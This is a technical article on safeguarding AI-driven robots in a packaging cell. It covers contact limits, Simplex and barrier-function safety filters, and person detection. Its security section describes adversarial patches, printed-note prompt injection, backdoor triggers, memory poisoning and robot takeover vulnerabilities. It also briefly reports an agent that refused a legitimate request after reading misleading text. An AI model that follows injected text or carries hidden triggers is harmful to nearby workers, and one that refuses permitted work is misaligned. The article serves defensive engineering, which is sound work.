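| Force limit, sustained | 140 N | 140 N |
| Force limit, brief | 280 N | 280 N |
| Reduced mass with the robot | 0.54 kg | 4.84 kg |
| Speed limit if the body part can move away | 1.39 m/s | 0.81 m/s |
| Speed limit if something holds the body part in place | 0.22 m/s | 0.38 m/s |

A free hand tolerates a faster robot than the chest does because the hand is light and the robot pushes it aside. If the robot traps the hand against the machine's frame, the hand can't move away and absorbs all the robot's energy. The reduced mass is then the robot's full 5.5 kg, the lower force limit applies, and the permitted speed falls by more than 80 percent. The robot in the packaging cell moves at 1.0 m/s, which is acceptable for a free hand but too fast for a chest or a trapped hand.

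Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the permitted force when a body part is trapped but still calculating as if it could move away. For the hand in this example, that method would allow the machine to move at 0.70 m/s. A stricter calculation, which treats the hand as unable to move away, gives a force of about 450 N at that speed, more than three times the limit. The two methods give nearly the same result for the chest, which is too heavy to move far even when it is free. A designer should use the stricter method wherever a hand could be caught, such as at the opening where the trays go in.

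The paper's published speeds are higher than those in the table. For an arm of almost the same effective mass, they work out at about 1.99 m/s for brief contact with a hand and 0.88 m/s with a chest. With the hand's mass and stiffness given above, 1.99 m/s would produce about 400 N instead of the permitted 280 N. The paper's speeds may be based on a higher force limit, or on pressure instead of force. A designer should check the assumptions behind a research paper's speeds before using them.

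If the robot can't determine which part of the body it might hit, its speed limit has to suit the most sensitive part, usually the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 m/s for brief contact with the face and 0.10 m/s if the head is trapped. The reduced-speed function required by the 2025 standard can exceed both limits, because it may run at up to 0.25 m/s, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the committee that works on these standards. In the packaging cell, a worker who bends down to look into the opening puts their face at the height of the robot's arms.

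These calculations are only a starting point for tests on the real machine. The robot's effective mass is hard to estimate because it changes with the arm's position and the direction of impact. ISO/TS 15066 approximates it as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, which can be too high or too low. In a lawsuit cited by Yang and colleagues, a former safety engineer at Figure AI alleges that its humanoids can strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The claim is unproven, but force measurements at the robot's working speeds would help settle it.

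### Sharp and hot objects

The speed limits above do not apply if the robot is holding something sharp. Pressure is force divided by contact area, and Zanella and colleagues note that the tabulated force limits are usually based on an area of no more than 1 cm². If the corner of a broken tray touches the hand over 0.05 cm², the same 280 N produces 20 times the pressure. To keep the pressure unchanged, the force would have to fall to 14 N and the speed from 1.39 to about 0.07 m/s. Even this may be too fast, because the formula treats flesh as a spring that compresses and recovers, but a sharp edge can cut it.

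Heat can injure someone however slowly the machine moves. A robot that rests a freshly sealed tray on a worker's arm may stay far below every force limit and still burn them. The risk of a burn depends on temperature and length of contact, and the formula includes neither. ISO 10218-2 refers to a separate standard for hot surfaces. It also gives a hot metal bolt as an example of a small load that is harmful, and a box of paper tissues as an example of a large load that is harmless.

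For this reason, ISO counts the workpiece as part of the robot application and no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only a complete application can qualify as collaborative. This is difficult to apply to a robot that can pick up whatever it finds. If someone leaves a film cutter on the tray cart and the VLA robot moves it out of the way, the contact limits calculated for trays no longer apply, although the arm and its software are the same. The robot could keep its full separation distance whenever it holds an unfamiliar object, but keeping cutters off the cart is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model recognising what is in the gripper.

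## Detecting people and stopping without the agent

A model that may not recognise a film cutter in the gripper may also fail to recognise a person in front of it. Engineers therefore add a safety channel of sensors, logic and stopping devices that work without the agent and can override it. The sealing machine in the packaging cell already has one, consisting of its light curtain, door switch, safety controller and the switches that cut power to the drive. This channel takes no data from the VLA model or the supervisor, so an error in either model can't keep the sealing head moving. The wheeled robot also needs a safety channel, which is harder to build because the robot moves among people.

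### Why the agent itself can stay unproven

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed much of the theory behind such channels. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow program they have proved correct and a fast one too complicated to prove. They let the fast program rearrange a list, while a small proven program stops it from adding, changing or deleting items and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct however many errors the fast program contains.

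Nobody can check a robot's movement in this way, because there is no simple test for whether reaching towards a cart is "correct". Sha proposes checking only whether a simple, proven controller could still recover after the movement. The Boeing 777 works similarly. Its complex main flight control software should keep the aircraft within conditions that a second controller, which uses control laws from the older 747, can handle.

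According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a more complex main controller does not make the safety mechanism harder to prove, and engineers need not repeat the proof when that controller changes. This makes frequent retraining more practical. However, engineers do have to repeat the proof if an update comes with a heavier gripper that lengthens the stopping time.

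Hobbs and colleagues also warn that using the mechanism still requires some confidence in the main controller. If a robot drives towards people 50 times a day, it relies on its safety channel every time, with a small chance each time that the channel fails.

Sha lists three properties that engineers still have to prove: faults in the complicated part must not corrupt the simple part, the simple part must act in time, and it must keep working despite the faults engineers assumed could occur. The first property is a good reason not to run the stopping logic on the same computer as the VLA model. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that no command should be able to bypass the safety layer. A service port that sends commands straight to the motors would break this rule.

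### Switching to a proven controller

Sha's design for moving machines is called Simplex. It has a capable controller, a simple backup and a monitor that chooses between them. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule in two lines, which in words are:

- If the agent's command would leave the machine in the safe set, carry it out.
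- Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's command.

The safe set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no controller can stop it in time.

The robot in the packaging cell brakes at 3.33 m/s², so the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance d is √(2 × 3.33 × d). At 0.15 m from the machine's frame, that speed is 1.0 m/s. If the monitor checks 20 times a second, the robot travels another 0.05 m at that speed before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to braking at 0.20 m.

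The backup only has to maintain or recover safety, so it does not need to be able to load trays. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difference in ability as fundamental to Simplex. Braking may be enough for a robot arm, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and needs a different backup. In one case, the unproven controller was a human pilot. A student flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 lost consciousness, and the jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, an automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

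Engineers must also decide when the agent gets control back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the state is safe again, while a latched one also waits for something else, such as an operator pressing a reset button. Latching suits a stop caused by someone entering a machine, because the person may still be inside after the sensor stops detecting them.

Simplex can be restrictive because the agent may go only where the backup is proven to work. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave a mobile robot several backup controllers and chose among them according to the circumstances, which gave the main controller more room. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

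### Altering a movement as little as necessary

A control barrier function lets a filter adjust the agent's command without replacing it entirely. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method. Engineers choose a function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter accepts a command u only if

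ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is how fast h changes under the command. On the right, α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero, and the simplest choice multiplies h by a constant. h may fall quickly well inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. If the agent's command breaks the rule, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest command that satisfies it.

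Suppose an arm moves in a straight line towards the machine's frame and must stay at least 0.10 m away. If d is the distance to the frame, h = d − 0.10. h decreases at the arm's speed v, so ḣ = −v. With a constant of 2 per second, the inequality becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.10).

| Distance to the frame | Highest permitted speed | Result if the model requests 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
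| 0.35 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 |

The arm slows down gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment. From 1.0 m/s, it never has to brake harder than 2 m/s² to follow these limits, and it can manage that.

Protecting people is harder than avoiding frames because people move. If someone walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the limit becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.10) − 1.6, which reaches zero when the person is 0.90 m away. At 0.60 m the limit is −0.6 m/s, so the arm has to back away. If there is a wall behind the arm, no command can satisfy the inequality.

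*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) adds a filter of this kind to a VLA model called π0.5. At the start of a task, software finds an object the robot should not touch and represents it as an ellipsoid. The filter then keeps five ellipsoids around the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm away from it. In simulations with mostly moving objects, the filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 65.62 to 27.27 percent and raised the share in which the robot finished its task without a collision from 29.35 to 50.43 percent. A small physical arm touched the object in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The filter nearly always took at most 2.2 milliseconds, while the model took 177 even after optimisation.

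A collision rate of 27 percent is still very high for a method that rests on a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the object stands still and the filter has the object's exact position. In the experiment, the filter updated the position from camera images every 0.25 seconds. Objects moved at 5 cm/s, so they travelled about 1 cm between updates, but a walking person would cover 40 cm. When no command satisfied the inequality, the filter let the model's original command through, whereas a filter meant to protect people should stop the robot.

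Filters for humanoids also depend on good information about the surroundings. According to *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), one filter takes obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset instead of sensors on the robot, and another assumes that the layout is already known. Such filters are probably most useful for reducing how often the safety channel has to act, but the channel still needs a dependable way to detect people.

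### Light curtains, laser scanners and learned detectors

A light curtain is triggered by anything opaque that interrupts a beam, so it does not have to recognise people. If a lamp in the curtain burns out, the receiver gets no light and the machine stops. A safety laser scanner works similarly, sweeping a beam across a flat area, often at about shin height, and reporting anything within a set distance.

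A learned detector locates people in camera images or lidar measurements. It can cover a whole room and distinguish workers from pallets, so the robot does not have to stop for every pallet. But when it fails to recognise someone, its output is the same as if that person were not there.

| Situation | Light curtain | Safety laser scanner | Learned detector on the robot | Learned detector using cameras in the building |
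|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person behind a cart | Detects them only as they cross the beams | Blocked by the cart | Blocked by the cart | May have a clear view from another angle |
| Person crouching | Detects them if the beams reach low enough | Usually detects them, but misses a head or hand above the beam | May miss them if the training images mostly show people standing | May also miss them, as a crouching person seen from above has an unfamiliar outline |
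| Unusual clothing | No effect | Little effect if the material reflects enough light | May miss someone in a hooded suit or carrying a large box | Same weakness |
| Dust | Tends to cause unnecessary stops | Tends to cause unnecessary stops | Can hide a person without causing a stop | Same weakness, and lenses high on a wall are harder to clean |

Researchers at Siemens relied on this difference when they built a test cell for a small humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a light curtain across the cell's open side and an onboard lidar that can also stop the robot when it detects an obstacle. The researchers left the lidar out of their safety argument because they had not established its performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot.

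Cameras in the building can help detect people who are hidden from the robot. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety*, a product page, describes a driverless forklift that loads trailers while fixed cameras monitor the trailer's interior and the docking area. The forklift runs at full speed when the area is empty, and a safety function starts when somebody enters. The page reports that the inspection company TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected this safety concept, but it gives no detection rates.

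Moving a sensor can mean retraining the detector. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) retrains several existing models for a lidar that looks down on a crane's workspace, using data the researchers collected and labelled at their own site. It measures performance separately at different distances. A plant that buys a detector should ask for results from a sensor mounted at the height and angle the plant will use.

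A simpler algorithm can guarantee that it will detect a crouching person within a certain distance. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an obstacle detector for self-driving cars that groups lidar points without any learning. The detector is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If k were 0.05 and b were 0.2 m, it would be certain to detect a standing person 1.7 m tall up to 30 m away, a crouching person 0.8 m tall up to 12 m away, and a person lying down, 0.3 m high, up to 2 m away. The vehicle therefore has to travel slowly enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain for the lowest of these postures it might encounter.

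In Perception Simplex, the earlier version of this system, the simple detector overrode the learned one with a full stop whenever the learned one missed an obstacle that mattered. This caused unnecessary stops. Bansal and colleagues first let the learned software propose another action within the safety limits, and stop the vehicle only if that action also fails the check.

Disagreement between detectors can reveal an error. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes one channel that looks for high-visibility vests and others that look for people. If the other channels detect a person within 4 m but the vest channel finds no vest, the robot could stop, since the worker may not be wearing one. This doesn't protect someone without a vest whom the other channels miss. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) instead uses a second model to flag when a detector has probably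 missed something important. The paper presents this model as an additional layer, because it can also miss things.

### How far learned detection is from the required reliability

Suppose people approach a robot ten times an hour and its detector misses 0.1 percent of those approaches. The detector then misses 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 approaches an hour, or one every 100 hours. A safety function at performance level d must have fewer than 0.000001 dangerous failures an hour, so the detector's miss rate is 10,000 times that limit.

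To get below the limit, the detector would have to miss fewer than one approach in ten million. Testing alone would require about 30 million approaches without a miss to show this with 95 percent confidence. At ten approaches an hour, that would take about 340 years of continuous running.

If a second detector had the same miss rate and the two made independent errors, the combined rate would fall to 0.00001 an hour, still ten times the limit. The errors probably would not be independent, since dust or an awkward posture can make both detectors miss a person.

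Not every missed person gets hurt, because the robot may be moving slowly or in another direction. Even if only one miss in 100 led to an injury, the rate would be 100 times the limit.

The comparison shows the scale of the problem, but it mixes two different measures. A performance level covers dangerous failures of the safety function, such as those from broken components, but does not measure how well the system detects people. If the camera, computer and detector all work as built but miss a crouching worker, the miss does not count as such a failure. In principle, a system's electronics could meet level d while its detector missed one person in a thousand. A buyer therefore needs both the performance level and the miss rate, with a description of the people and conditions in the tests.

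In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) similarly note that ISO 10218 typically requires level d for the riskiest functions of industrial robots. They say this approach is well understood for fairly simple functions but less adequate for perception and balance, where a robot can cause harm without malfunctioning. They recommend also using methods like those in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for systems that work as designed but not well enough.

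Short trials can't show that a detector rarely misses people. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran two robot arms without a fence on an electric-motor production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. A neural network detected obstacles from lidar measurements, and the arms slowed or stopped when someone came near, then resumed by themselves. The operator came to load or unload parts about every 12 to 15 minutes, or 20 to 25 times in total. Even if the network detected the operator every time, 25 visits would rule out only miss rates above about 11 percent.

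### A camera system aimed at performance level d

In April 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, described a system that tries to make learned detection dependable enough for a safety function. It runs on two inexpensive processors near the robot. A language model helps turn written safety rules into checks that a computer can carry out, but only during design, and engineers verify the results. While the robot is working, ordinary software applies the checks to the output of a learned person detector. The main one is

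d ≥ v_max × T_stop + d_offset

Here d is the distance to the person, v_max is the highest speed at which person and robot approach each other, and T_stop is the delay from camera to stop signal. The last term allows for braking, and the paper's example sets it to 1.5 times the robot's braking distance. The robot stops if someone is too close, slows down if they are a little farther away, and otherwise runs at full speed.

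Each processor handles the images and produces a stop signal independently. The two exchange regular signals to show they are running, and each monitors the other's voltage. The researchers measured the delay over 10,000 cycles in three scenes.

| Scene | Average delay | Longest delay measured |
|---|---|---|
| One worker in clear view | 35.0 ms | 57.7 ms |
| One worker partly hidden | 35.0 ms | 52.6 ms |
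| Two or more workers | 39.5 ms | 53.9 ms |

These delays are short. In the packaging cell, where person and robot approach each other at up to 2.6 m/s, the longest one adds 0.15 m to the required distance. But 10,000 cycles cover only a few minutes of operation, so a longer delay could still occur. The software orders an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds its time limit.

Huang and colleagues also introduced faults on purpose. The system detected a frozen AI unit in 2 milliseconds, a voltage drop in 38 and a lost signal from the other processor in 52. It took about two seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the software waits to avoid false alarms. A person can walk 3.2 m in that time. The other processor should continue protecting people, as long as only one has failed. A processor that has to restart is unavailable for about 40 seconds.

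The distance check needs more scrutiny than the delays. With the packaging robot's braking distance of 0.15 m and the longest measured delay, it requires only 0.37 m between person and robot, while the standard separation formula requires 1.08 m. Most of the difference comes from the 0.48 m that the person walks while the robot is braking, which the check leaves out. The check also has no separate allowance for position errors or for a hand reaching past the sensor. A designer who notices these omissions can compensate by choosing a larger offset.

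Huang and colleagues call their system a practical path towards level d but do not claim full certification. Two channels that monitor each other are a common way to meet that level, and in the experiments the system detected several kinds of hardware fault. However, the paper reports neither the rate of dangerous failures per hour nor how often the detector misses a person. The test with a partly hidden worker measured speed, not detection. Since the two processors have the same design, the second protects against a broken chip but probably not against a posture that the detector fails to recognise.

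### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

A safety channel also needs a safe state to put the robot into. For most machines, this means stopped and without power to the motors. A two-legged humanoid would fall if its motors lost power, because it stays upright only while its software keeps adjusting its joints. Prather and Keller note that a humanoid is not necessarily safe even with its power off and all its brakes locking the joints, because the locked pose may be unstable.

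The average humanoid weighs 66 kg, according to Prather and Keller, and a large one may weigh about 90 kg. A fall that lowers a 90 kg robot's centre of mass by 0.8 m releases about 700 joules. The packaging robot's arm, with an effective mass of 5.5 kg and a speed of 1.0 m/s, has less than 3 joules of kinetic energy.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls this problem the fail-passive gap. When someone interrupts the light curtain in the Siemens cell, a safety-rated PLC sends a wireless stop command to the robot. A computer on the robot, which has no safety rating, receives the command and signals the balancing software to keep the robot standing still. Engineers can grade everything up to the PLC's output with existing methods. In a conventional machine, the last step is a pair of switches with known failure rates that cut the power. In the humanoid, the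 last step depends on the unrated computer and the manufacturer's balancing software, so the complete stop has no performance level. Simplex has the same difficulty, because its backup controller would have to be proven and would also have to balance the robot.

One remedy is a controlled collapse, in which the robot crouches, kneels or sits down before its power goes off. This takes time, floor space and working motors, so it may not help if the battery fails in mid-stride. The Siemens researchers point out that work on falling robots has mostly aimed to keep them upright or limit the damage, rather than to certify a stop. They mention one system that uses a neural network to predict whether the robot can still stop safely and intervenes before it is too late, but this offers only a probability of a safe stop. A robot that swings an arm or takes a quick step to regain its balance may also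 hit someone who was at a safe distance before.

A robot whose base has enough wheels to stand without power avoids most of these problems. It can still tip over if it brakes hard or holds a heavy load far from its base, but engineers know how to calculate when this will happen. It can't climb stairs, but that matters little on a flat factory floor.

Lighter arms reduce the harm from contact. In November 2026 the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) announced AIR, a wheeled humanoid with motors in its torso and tendons that move its arms. The company says the arms have almost no mass and give way on contact, but its press release contains no force measurements. It plans to obtain the CE marking, which machinery needs for sale in the EU, in 2027. If the packaging robot's arm had an effective mass of 1 kg instead of 5.5 kg, the speed limit would rise from 0.22 to 0.51 m/s for a trapped hand and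 from 0.81 to 1.79 m/s for a chest that can move away. A 2 kg tray in the gripper would triple the effective mass and cancel much of this gain.

For robots that walk, the most dependable remedy at present is an exclusion zone that people may not enter while the robot is standing or moving. The average humanoid is 1.63 m tall, so it can hit someone at least that far away when it falls, and farther if its arms are outstretched or it is walking. The zone must also include the distance a person could walk in the time the robot takes to sit down. Work on ISO 25785-1, a dedicated standard for balancing robots, began only in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Until that standard is finished, a plant that wants people and humanoids to work side by side has good reason to choose humanoids with wheels.

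## Defending the agent and the machinery against attackers

The stopping devices described so far are meant for accidents, when a part breaks or a model makes a mistake. An attacker can change the safety controller's program so that it no longer stops anything. How much an attacker can do depends on what they can reach. A visitor can leave an object on the tray cart and a supplier can print anything on a box label, but someone on another continent needs a way into the plant's network.

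### What the agent sees

Researchers can compute visual patterns that cause a VLA model to make mistakes. An attacker first needs a model to develop such a pattern on, which is easy to find because several VLA models are free to download. The attacker must then place the pattern in view of the cameras, on an object or a printed sheet.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, tested a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm against two VLA models, π0 and RDT. On a real two-armed robot doing five tasks, the ball cut π0's success rate from 60 to 28 percent and RDT's from 43 to 18 percent. In simulation, with 13 tasks, success rates fell by an average of between 31 and 40 percentage points. In cluttered scenes with changing light, the models succeeded in only about a third of attempts without the ball and almost none with it. The paper's results show that more than 80 percent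 of the simulated effect carried over to the real robot, though one sentence in the paper wrongly gives this figure as the real robot's loss.

The researchers did not report a test with a plain ball, so some of the loss may come from having any unexpected object on the table. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did make this comparison. The team developed a printed patch, 25 cm square, on one robot model in simulation and used it unchanged on four others. Each model made 400 attempts under each condition. The team made two patches, and the table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the one that was more effective on average.

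| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, used to develop the patch | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

An attacker therefore doesn't need a copy of the plant's own model. In the middle column, a random pattern alone reduced FastWAM's successes by about a third, so a patterned cloth or a new sticker on the cart might have a similar effect even in a plant that nobody is attacking. The patch worked best directly under the object the robot had to handle. Elsewhere on the table, the robot's success rates stayed between about 50 and 91 percent. Printed versions also disrupted a real robot, though the main paper gives no success rates for that test.

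Many earlier patches looked like coloured noise, which an alert worker might notice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents patches that look like ordinary pictures and tests them on OpenVLA and π0-FAST. Against OpenVLA in simulation, a patch developed using only the model's output movements had an attack success rate of 86 percent, compared with 39.5 percent for a harmless patch and 23.5 percent for no patch. The measure therefore evidently counts ordinary failures as well. The paper also reports that printed patches steered a real arm, and that common ways of cleaning up camera images did not remove the effect.

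These studies mostly measure failed tasks, such as dropping a tray, which may not injure anyone. Their closest measure of safety is how far the arm strays from its normal path. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, the gripper's average distance from that path was 19 to 27 percent of the distance between the path's start and end. If the robot in the packaging cell moves a tray 0.8 m from the cart to the opening, that is 15 to 22 cm. Engineers should therefore calculate separation distances for an arm that may go anywhere within its reach, not only along its usual path.

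Failures also bring people closer to the machinery. At one tray every 40 seconds, a patch that cut the success rate from 98 to 50 percent would raise failures from about two an hour to 45, and the operator would soon lean over the cart to find out why.

The plant can keep the cart and table plain, restrict who may put things there, and compare the camera image with a stored picture of the empty workplace at the start of each shift. Cameras at different angles help somewhat. The ball lowered the models' performance by 14 to 19 percentage points when only one camera saw it, about half the drop when all three did. None of these measures is dependable enough to protect people, but the light curtain still is, because printed patterns don't affect it.

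### What the agent reads or is told

Prompt injection is the placing of text where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. Language models receive both instructions and information as text, and *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces such attacks to a failure to keep the two apart. In the packaging cell, the supervisor might read the film supplier's manual and the maintenance log, while the robot's cameras see every label on the cart. An attacker who can put text in any of these places doesn't need a password, and anyone who can report a fault can write in the maintenance log.

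Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a robot's workspace containing plastic fruit, vegetables and three baskets, with a printed note on the table. They asked three models which item the robot should pick up and where to put it. The 5,670 trials included some with a harmless note for comparison. The attack notes produced the intended result in 27.0 percent of cases with GPT-4o, 29.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 percent with Qwen3-VL-32B. No robot moved during the tests, and all three models are old by late 2026 standards.

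Even the 5 percent figure understates the risk, because it is an average over 20 notes and an attacker can try many notes and keep the ones that work. Clearer commands did not help either. Gemini followed the note in 41 percent of cases when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21 percent when it only named a kind of item and a basket. In nearly every successful attack, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had read the text and given it more weight than the operator's command.

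The researchers tested three defences. A warning in the model's instructions stopped 75 to 100 percent of the attacks, depending on the model, and two-stage verification stopped 85 to 100 percent. Blanking out all text in the image before the model received it stopped every attack, but a robot that has to read labels can't use this defence.

Ignoring all written text can also be dangerous. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a small robot arm whose GPT-4o agent had to put a toy in a box. A handwritten note warned that the paint was wet and nobody should touch it, but the agent moved the toy anyway. In another test, irrelevant words in a nearby picture made the agent raise a false alarm and refuse a legitimate request. The researchers' own filter handled both cases correctly, but two demonstrations are weak evidence. When someone is inside a machine, a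 plant should rely on a padlock on the power supply rather than on a robot reading a warning sign, because the padlock works whether or not the robot understands it.

An instruction given to one agent can also affect others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) simulated several kitchen robots controlled by one system, with attack text meant to make them break objects or put a knife in a microwave. By default, the system sends all the robots' observations to the language model in a single request, so text that only one robot has seen can influence the others. Making a separate request for each robot reduced the attacks' success but did not eliminate it. The simulation inserted the text directly into the robots' observations, so the attacks would probably succeed somewhat less often against real robots that have to read it through a camera.

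In the packaging cell, a false entry in the maintenance log might lead the supervisor to run the machine at 25 cycles a minute. The PLC would reject that speed, but it would accept 20 even when the operator has just cleared a jam and expects a slow start. Limits on authority therefore contain the attack but don't prevent it. The plant can add protection by restricting what information from text reaches the agent that gives commands. A barcode reader can send that agent a product code instead of a picture of the label. A separate agent can read the log and pass on only the number of jams. An instruction hidden in the log could still corrupt that number, but the supervisor wouldn't receive the instruction itself.

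### What the agent learned from

An attacker who can alter the demonstrations used to train a robot can change how it behaves later. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes backdoor attacks, which build a hidden trigger into a model. The model works normally until the trigger appears, for instance a particular object in the camera image. The attacker needs access to the plant's recordings, a public dataset or the base model the supplier started from. Most plants don't make their own base model, so they depend on how well other organisations guard theirs.

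In the packaging cell, the robot might load trays correctly for months and then swing an arm towards the operator when the trigger comes into view. Acceptance tests would probably miss this, because even ten thousand successful loads don't test how the robot responds to a trigger that was absent from all of them.

Some agents also keep notes on what worked before. An attacker can corrupt these notes so that the agent repeats the same unsafe behaviour, which the survey calls memory poisoning. For example, if an attacker's message led the supervisor to record falsely that a certain film runs best at top speed, the supervisor would repeat the mistake whenever that film was used, even long after someone had deleted the message.

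Downloaded skills, which tell an agent how to do a task or use a tool, can be malicious too. ESET told Computer Weekly that it had scanned nearly 800,000 skills since March 2026, blocked more than 3,000 as malicious and flagged another 25,000 as suspicious. These figures cover AI agents in general, not robots, and ESET sells protection against such threats.

The main defence is to know where everything came from. The plant should record who made each demonstration, keep a copy that nobody can overwrite, and compare digital fingerprints of the files before every retraining. The supervisor's notes should expire unless a person confirms them. None of these measures would reveal a trigger that a supplier unknowingly passed on, so the arm's speed and force limits must hold even when the model behaves as an attacker wants.

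### The robot's software and radio links

Attackers can also bypass the model and take over the computer it runs on. In May 2026 Universal Robots disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of its robot arms. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. If one of the controller's network services was switched on, anyone who could reach that service could run commands on the controller without a password. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw, and nobody had reported an attack using it when the company published its notice.

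Unitree is a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots. In September 2025, researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that four of its models use to set up Wi-Fi. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (IEEE Spectrum, 2025) reports that an attacker within radio range could take complete control of a robot, which could then find and infect others nearby by itself.

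The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May. According to the timeline in AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from a group of security researchers, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE lists both as affecting software up to version 1.5.2. *CVE-2026-76640* (INCIBE, 2026) describes an attack over Bluetooth by someone nearby, and *CVE-2026-76639* (INCIBE, 2026) describes an attack from a neighbouring device on the network. Laflamme warned that an attacker could disable collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 40 kg. The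 attack can spread from one G1 to another, but Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026).

This time Unitree worked with the researcher, fixed the vulnerability in its cloud service within about two months, and paid a $5,000 reward. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) found no confirmed software release that fixes them.

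Attackers can also reach a robot through shared programs. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22179* (2026) describes a flaw in the app for Unitree's four-legged Go2 robot. A malicious program from the app's community marketplace could run an attacker's code on the robot of any owner who imported it.

In the packaging cell, an attacker who controls the robot's main computer could drive the robot into the operator. A safety laser scanner would still stop the robot if it has its own controller and its own way to cut power to the motors. If the person detection and speed limits are only programs on the main computer, the attacker can switch them off. A buyer should ask the maker which arrangement the robot has, because a brochure may not show the difference.

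A plant can protect itself partly by switching off what it doesn't use. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to disable Bluetooth and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. For future purchases, a maker's response to its last reported flaw is probably a better guide than its claims about security.

### The plant network and the controllers

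Juraj Janosik of ESET told Computer Weekly that stolen passwords, the fleet management console, cloud services and the update channel are often easier ways in than the robot itself. They also let an attacker do more, since someone who controls the update channel can change every robot on a site.

An attacker who gets into one robot arm could go on to reach a whole fleet and the machines connected to it. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who discovered the PolyScope flaw, says in SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that the networks around these arms are often flat, meaning that no barriers separate the devices on them. *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), an article from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, describes such a robot as a vulnerable computer with more torque, and a fence around its cell does not help against such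 an attack.

Researchers are now testing AI agents that attack industrial controllers. Xu and colleagues describe agents that can carry out a whole chain of attack steps automatically.

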